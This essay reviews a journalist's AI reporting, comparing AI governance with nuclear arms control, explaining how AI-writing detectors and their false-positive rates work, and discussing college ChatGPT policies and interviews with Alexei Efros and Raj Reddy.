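In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security center at Stanford, objects that equating AI with a nuclear attack is misleadingly simple and could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. But the signers were comparing only priority, and two dangers can deserve equal priority even if one kills within hours and the other builds up over years. The comparison is more problematic when people use it to design institutions, as Stewart warned.

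Nuclear inspection depends on bookkeeping. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to make, and inspectors can check a civilian plant's records against what they measure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find only 82, eight kilograms are missing, roughly the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. This method works because the same plutonium can't be in two places. A trained AI model is a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place, so the same kind of check wouldn't reveal the theft.

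Inspectors could count the specialized chips used to train large models, and Bengio's proposal to register systems above a set amount of computing power relies on a similar measure. But chips are only a rough guide to what a model can do. According to AI Frontiers, outsiders can estimate the size of a rival's data centers far more easily than the abilities of its AI. Even weapons that can be counted have produced false alarms. In the 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead first in bombers and then in missiles, but it was ahead in neither.

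Countries can also use warhead counts to decide how many warheads are enough. China has about 600 to the United States' 3,700 and still deters an attack, since even a few surviving warheads could destroy cities. Many policymakers believe that falling behind in AI would mean losing everything. They may be wrong, but as long as they believe it, they will find it hard to accept a fixed level of AI the way they have accepted fixed numbers of warheads.

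AI and nuclear weapons also differ in who owns them. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and have owned them ever since, so arms treaties cover arsenals that the signatories control. Private companies own most of the leading AI models. A government that signs an AI treaty would first need authority over its own companies, which is a good reason for the Bulletin to investigate their power. But a government can license, fine or sue a company at home, which it can't do to a foreign army.

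Both technologies have civilian uses, but on very different scales. A country can have electricity and modern medicine without enriching uranium, so outsiders can reasonably ask it not to. Few governments would agree to a similar request to give up AI in offices, hospitals and laboratories. Military and civilian AI also overlap more closely, because armed forces are adapting commercial language models trained largely on the open internet. Publishing less, as Sharadin proposes, might slow the spread of dangerous methods, but it would also keep useful ones from people with harmless purposes.

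These difficulties all complicate verification. An inspector can seal a container of plutonium and check the seal a year later, but a developer can alter an AI model after an inspection, and experts dispute whether even the standard tests measure a model's abilities properly. Biological weapons may be a better comparison here, since much of the same equipment makes both vaccines and weapons, and the treaty that bans them has no inspectorate. In 2025, James Revill warned in the Bulletin that Donald Trump's plan to use AI to check compliance with that treaty faced technical and political obstacles.

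The promise between Biden and Xi has the same weakness. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, suggests extending it to every nuclear-armed state, or having leaders make the pledge individually if they can't agree on a joint text. Such pledges would make a shared rule explicit and require little of governments. But other countries can't readily inspect the software behind a rival's nuclear warnings, and governments are unlikely to reveal it.

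## Reporting for other publications: ChatGPT in colleges and two AI pioneers

For Inside Higher Ed, D'Agostino wrote about AI that students and professors could already use. Most of these articles cover teaching and cheating, with little about human survival. Her two Quanta interviews with AI pioneers cover a wider range of topics, and in both she asks what could go wrong.

### Computing pioneers in Heidelberg

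In September 2022, D'Agostino reported from the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a yearly meeting in Germany where winners of the top prizes in mathematics and computing mentor 200 young researchers. The forum's foundation has given her a fellowship, according to Spencer Fellows. Inside Higher Ed's *Pioneers discuss the challenges facing computer science* (2022) came out on September 30, two months before ChatGPT. Academica's *Computer science researchers discuss challenges, obstacles in the field*, an item in a Canadian news digest, names her as the author.

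She asked the laureates what was going wrong in their field, especially in universities. Many of their answers had little to do with AI: departments couldn't hire enough teachers, industry paid three times as much, and only three of 75 Turing Award winners had been women. She briefly mentions Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end mankind, and a recent paper in which Google and Oxford scientists wrote that a sufficiently advanced artificial agent could have catastrophic consequences. Nobody she quotes discusses this risk. The next quotation mentions "existential challenges for mankind", but these are problems that computer scientists might help solve.

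The laureates worried more about the speed of research. In 2019, researchers posted more than three AI papers an hour to the main online archive, 148 times the rate in 1994. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, put the half-life of knowledge in machine learning at about three months. Taken literally, that would mean a sixteenth of a course's content is still valid a year later.

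Others worried about computing's effects on people. Barbara Liskov of MIT said that computer scientists had naively welcomed online groups for like-minded people, and that students must learn to anticipate harm as well as study ethics. Shannon Vallor, an ethicist at the University of Edinburgh, said that AI models' need for large amounts of data encourages surveillance. Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University complained that colleges mined student data mostly to catch plagiarists. He thought professors should encourage copying and spend their time checking whether students understood the ideas.

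### Teaching writing when machines can write

An Inside Higher Ed article on AI and college writing describes an experiment by Paul Fyfe, an English professor at North Carolina State University, who told students to "cheat" by working AI-generated text into their final essays and then to reflect on what they had done. D'Agostino almost certainly wrote the article, since her fellowship biography credits her with a piece on how AI is changing college writing. It probably dates from October or November 2022, because it refers to computing pioneers' trouble keeping up with AI but does not mention ChatGPT.

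She asked how to teach writing once anyone could get a passable essay in seconds. Michael Mindzak of Brock University in Ontario suggested considering a return to essays written in class. Ted Underwood of the University of Illinois thought policing every use of AI would be like micromanaging calculators in a math class. He preferred to ask whether the curriculum would prepare students for the 2030s, when word processors might include AI. Everyone she interviewed agreed that handing in an essay written entirely by AI was wrong, but they saw a large gray area in lesser uses of AI.

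Eighty-seven percent of Fyfe's students said that using AI was far more complicated than writing the essay themselves. D'Agostino takes this as a sign that writing with AI can demand real intellectual work. But these students had to blend the machine's prose with their own and then write about it, using tools older than ChatGPT. A student who only wants to avoid an assignment has a much easier task. Fyfe's students also found false statements and quotations from nonexistent experts in the AI's output, which is a better argument for letting students practice with it under supervision.

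The most revealing interview is with John Shahawy, founder of the AI writing tool Moonbeam. He admitted that he had no idea what professors wanted and had taken "a good guess". Underwood concluded that if a guess worked so well, academic writing might have become too predictable. The article ends close to Underwood's view that teachers should change their assignments before they try to detect AI-written work.

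In *ChatGPT Advice Academics Can Use Now*, from January 2023, Johann Neem of Western Washington University doubted that better assignments would be enough. He argued that students learn to think by struggling to find words. He said a student could turn an AI draft into a pretty good paper in about an hour and get credit for work they hadn't done (Western Washington University reproduced this answer under the same title). He worried even more that students would stop reading closely. *ChatGPT and the Future of University Assessment*, a commentary from the same month, cites D'Agostino for Neem's advice and suggests there is a case for more writing in class.

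D'Agostino also wrote *Designing Assignments in the ChatGPT Era*. A Private School Review response with the same title accepts that students will use ChatGPT and asks them to credit it, but expects some to pass off its work as their own. Fyfe had already pointed out that even honest students had no accepted way to cite a machine.

### How a detector works

Plagiarism software checks an essay for passages that match existing documents. This doesn't work on a chatbot's essay, because the wording is usually new. *Academics work to detect ChatGPT and other AI writing*, probably also by D'Agostino, covers the search for another way to tell human and machine prose apart. Jerz, in a teaching blog post of the same title, quotes a remark from the article that the two may one day be indistinguishable. Joseph Helble, president of Lehigh University, says in the article that students now need to master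 interpreting and using content more than the content itself.

An AI-writing detector converts patterns in a text into a probability that AI wrote it. University of Southern Mississippi's *What Turnitin Can and Cannot Do* stresses that this probability doesn't establish who wrote the text or what they intended. One common measure is perplexity, which describes how surprising a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text and calculates how likely each word was, given the words before it. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

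perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If every word had a one-in-four chance, the perplexity is 4, and less likely words raise it. Chatbots favor likely words, so their prose tends to score low, but so does plain human prose. People writing in a second language often use simpler words and sentences, so a detector that relies on perplexity is more likely to wrongly flag their work.

Turnitin, which also sells widely used plagiarism software, has said only that its detector looks for patterns common in AI writing. Vanderbilt University switched the detector off in August 2023 and complained that the company didn't say what those patterns were.

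### Why a low error rate still produces false accusations

A month after launching its AI detector in April 2023, Turnitin said the tool wrongly flagged about 1 percent of human-written documents and about 4 percent of human-written sentences. Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023) reports that the company had by then checked 38 million submissions and rated 3.5 percent of them, or about 1.3 million, as at least 80 percent AI-written.

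An error rate of 1 percent doesn't mean that 1 percent of accusations are false. The share of false accusations also depends on how many students cheat:

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − c)f ÷ [(1 − c)f + cd]

Here c is the share of essays written by AI, f is the chance that the detector wrongly flags a human essay, and d is the chance that it catches an AI one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a university checks 10,000 essays and AI wrote 1,000 of them. The detector catches 80 percent of the AI essays, or 800, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the 9,000 human ones, or 90, so about 10 percent of its flags are wrong. If AI wrote only 200 of the essays, the detector would catch 160 and wrongly flag 98, so 38 percent of its flags would be wrong even though it was just as accurate as before.

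An honest student's risk also grows with each essay. If each of 40 essays carried an independent 1 percent chance of a false flag, the student would have about a 33 percent chance of getting at least one before graduating. The errors probably aren't independent, though, so most students may never get a false flag, while a few whose natural style resembles a chatbot's get several.

Turnitin responded to complaints in 2023 by adding an asterisk to scores below 20 percent, raising the minimum length from 150 to 300 words, and changing how it handled sentences at the start and end of a document, where many errors occurred. These changes reduce false accusations but can't eliminate them.

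### Detectors in 2026

A recent test by the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan is fairly encouraging for Turnitin. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content* that Atamhenwan gave the detector 81 essays, some by people, some by AI and some mixed. It flagged none of the fully human essays but struggled with the mixed ones. The test is too small to confirm a false-positive rate below 1 percent. Even if all 81 essays had been human, a detector with a true false-positive rate of 3.6 percent would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them.

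Luckhurst's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* includes Turnitin's reply. The company says it no longer reports scores below 20 percent and accepts missing some AI text to avoid unfounded accusations. It also says real students' work might give different results from essays a researcher mixed artificially. That is a fair point, but Fyfe assigned mixed work too, and it falls in the gray area where professors most need help.

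Other detectors have had similar error rates. Northern Illinois University cites a Bloomberg test in which GPTZero and Copyleaks wrongly flagged 1 to 2 percent of 500 essays written before generative AI came out. A longtime Inside Higher Ed columnist who has written more than 800 pieces for the site also found that a detector had marked several of them as likely machine-generated.

Universities have drawn different conclusions about AI detectors. An AI initiative at Bowdoin College in Maine declines to support them (*The Case Against AI Detectors*, 2026). The University of Illinois Chicago's *Adapting Assignments for the Age of AI* acknowledges that some detectors have become more accurate but doesn't support them either. Chatham University's *Detecting AI Writing Is Difficult* allows them as a starting point for a review, but never as definitive proof. The California State University system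 paid an extra $163,000 for Turnitin's detector in 2025, according to Local News Matters (2025).

Teachers have a reasonable case for using AI detectors cautiously. Mills's *A brief update* describes a writing course whose students submit each major essay to a detector. The syllabus calls the result a kind of statistical guess, and the teacher considers it alongside other evidence. Knowing about the check may deter some students from cheating. But the other evidence has to be independent of the detector's result. If a teacher distrusts an essay because it sounds generic, and the detector flags it for the same reason, the teacher learns little from the flag.

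### College policies, then and now

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. A week later, in *GPT-4 Is Here. But Most Faculty Lack AI Policies*, D'Agostino (2023) asked whether colleges were keeping up. She opened with professors' replies to a survey question about how they had successfully used ChatGPT in class. Most replies amounted to "no" or "not yet", and one professor was thinking of quitting. Inside Higher Ed said the article showed faculty and administrators struggling to stay ahead of AI. D'Agostino also found people working hard on policies, including undergraduates in a Boston University ethics class who had drafted a blueprint for using ChatGPT in academic work.

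The survey came from Primary Research Group, a market research firm. In *Survey of US Higher Education Faculty 2023* (2023), 13.52 percent of respondents said that their college's administration had issued guidelines on ChatGPT, and the rest said that it hadn't. The answers reflect only what professors knew, so some may have missed guidelines that existed. The figure also doesn't show how many professors had rules of their own, which is the subject of D'Agostino's headline. Higher Ed Dive adds that community college teachers were more likely than others to call students' unattributed use of ChatGPT a major problem.

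Guidance on AI is easier to find in 2026, but agreement is no easier to reach. UIC, for example, advises instructors to put a clear AI policy in each syllabus and to explain their own AI use to students. This lets a programming course and a poetry course have different rules, but students may have to learn a new set for every class. Many arrive with habits already formed. *College Faculty Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (Angehr, Bloem and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier College Board research in which 84 percent of high school students reported using generative AI for schoolwork.

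Professors are also unsure what they may do themselves. Elon University and the national college association AAC&U (2026) surveyed 1,057 faculty members in late 2025. Insight Into Academia's *Higher Education Races to Keep Up With a Technology* reports that the faculty members split almost evenly on many questions about whether it was ethical to use AI to grade essays, answer students' emails or write parts of research articles. According to Columbia Gorge News, 92 percent had some or a lot of concern about students learning less, and 70 percent said a lack of training and support made AI hard to adopt. The respondents don't represent all American faculty, and the survey asked different questions from the 2023 one, so the two can't show how much policies have improved.

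### Alexei Efros on how machines see

On October 24, 2023, Quanta Magazine published D'Agostino's *The Computing Pioneer Helping AI See*, about Efros, whom she had earlier quoted from Heidelberg. Efros has poor eyesight and can't drive. He thinks this may have helped his research, because he relies on memory to fill in what his eyes miss. He says computers see only what is there now, while people connect it to everything they have seen before.

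Efros explains that engineers usually train an AI system on a huge collection of images, then stop training and put it to use. The system may fail if it encounters conditions that differ from its training data. A car trained in California has trouble with snow in Minnesota, whereas a field mouse that finds its way into a house soon learns where the food is. Companies try to solve this by collecting enough data to cover nearly every situation, but they still miss rare events. Efros works on test-time training, in which a system keeps learning from the images it encounters in use.

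D'Agostino then asked Efros whether he was worried about the risks AI posed to humanity. He said he greatly respected many of the researchers giving warnings and that many of their points were valid. But he said the biggest danger "right now" came from humans, and named nuclear war, climate change and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Efros, who was born in Russia, found the invasion particularly horrifying. When she asked whether he didn't worry about AI at all, he said no, then showed his level of worry by holding a hand at his head for Putin destroying the world, at his shoulders for climate change and at his feet for AI. He said AI accounted for fractions of a percent of his worry compared with the other two.

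Efros is ranking his present worries, and he does not estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. He could fear Putin most in 2023 and still expect AI to become very dangerous later. He also does not argue that researchers can keep advanced AI under control. His answer does conflict with Bengio's on priorities, since Bengio wanted governments to start preparing immediately.

### Raj Reddy on AI and prosperity

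D'Agostino met Reddy in Heidelberg for Quanta Magazine's *The AI Pioneer With Provocative Plans for Humanity*, published on December 4, 2024. Reddy has more reason than most to associate technology with progress. He grew up in a village in southern India, in a home without electricity or running water, and learned to write letters in sand. He later studied under John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", and won a Turing Award for his work on AI.

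He is optimistic because, he says, AI could in theory let everyone do a day's work in an hour. If people kept working full days, they would create ten times as much wealth, and governments could direct some of the extra effort to places that lack food, water or power. Workers who had lost their jobs to AI could make and install solar cells, for example.

The tenfold figure holds only if AI speeds up nearly all of a job. For example, if AI made half of the work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, a ten-hour job would take five and a half hours, and output would not quite double.

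D'Agostino pressed Reddy on who would benefit, pointing out that technology companies aren't known for altruism. He replied that governments should require that displaced workers keep their old pay for ten years, with the guarantee then falling gradually to 50 percent. If companies refused to retrain people for essential work, he said, governments should tax them more to fund the retraining. When she asked how to stop the wealthy from taking all the gains, he said that inequality would always exist but that more wealth would bring money and opportunities to more people. He said that most people in his village once couldn't afford a shirt, and that everyone there now dresses well.

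The village is good evidence that poor people can gain from uneven growth, but it doesn't show that they will gain from AI, which might replace their labor instead of making it more valuable. Reddy's taxes and pay guarantees are meant to deal with that, but they require governments strong enough to impose them. If a few AI companies gained political control, as Bengio had warned D'Agostino they might, such governments could be rare.

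Reddy was similarly confident about energy. He called AI's heavy use of electricity temporary and said governments could cap companies' share of the national supply, which would force them to find more efficient methods. D'Agostino didn't ask him about loss of control or human extinction in the published interview, so his optimism about prosperity isn't a reply to Bengio on either risk.

D'Agostino pressed Reddy most on his plan to prevent pandemic lockdowns by having governments monitor everyone's health through smartwatches. She asked whether he worried about authoritarian governments, and later whether the idea was "a bit fantastical", given how companies and governments had misused technology, especially against marginalized people. Reddy compared the watch to a driver's license or a passport, which people accept as ordinary requirements. He said that scientists would guarantee the data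 was anonymous and that people would have to opt in to share it.

But he also said that people would have to wear the watch, give the authorities access to its data, and show a "clean passport" on it to board a bus or plane during a pandemic. Few people could freely opt out on those terms. Unlike a driver's license, the watch would also monitor its owner's body all day. Anonymity is a problem too, because a bus driver can't turn away an infected passenger unless the watch shows that the passenger is infected.
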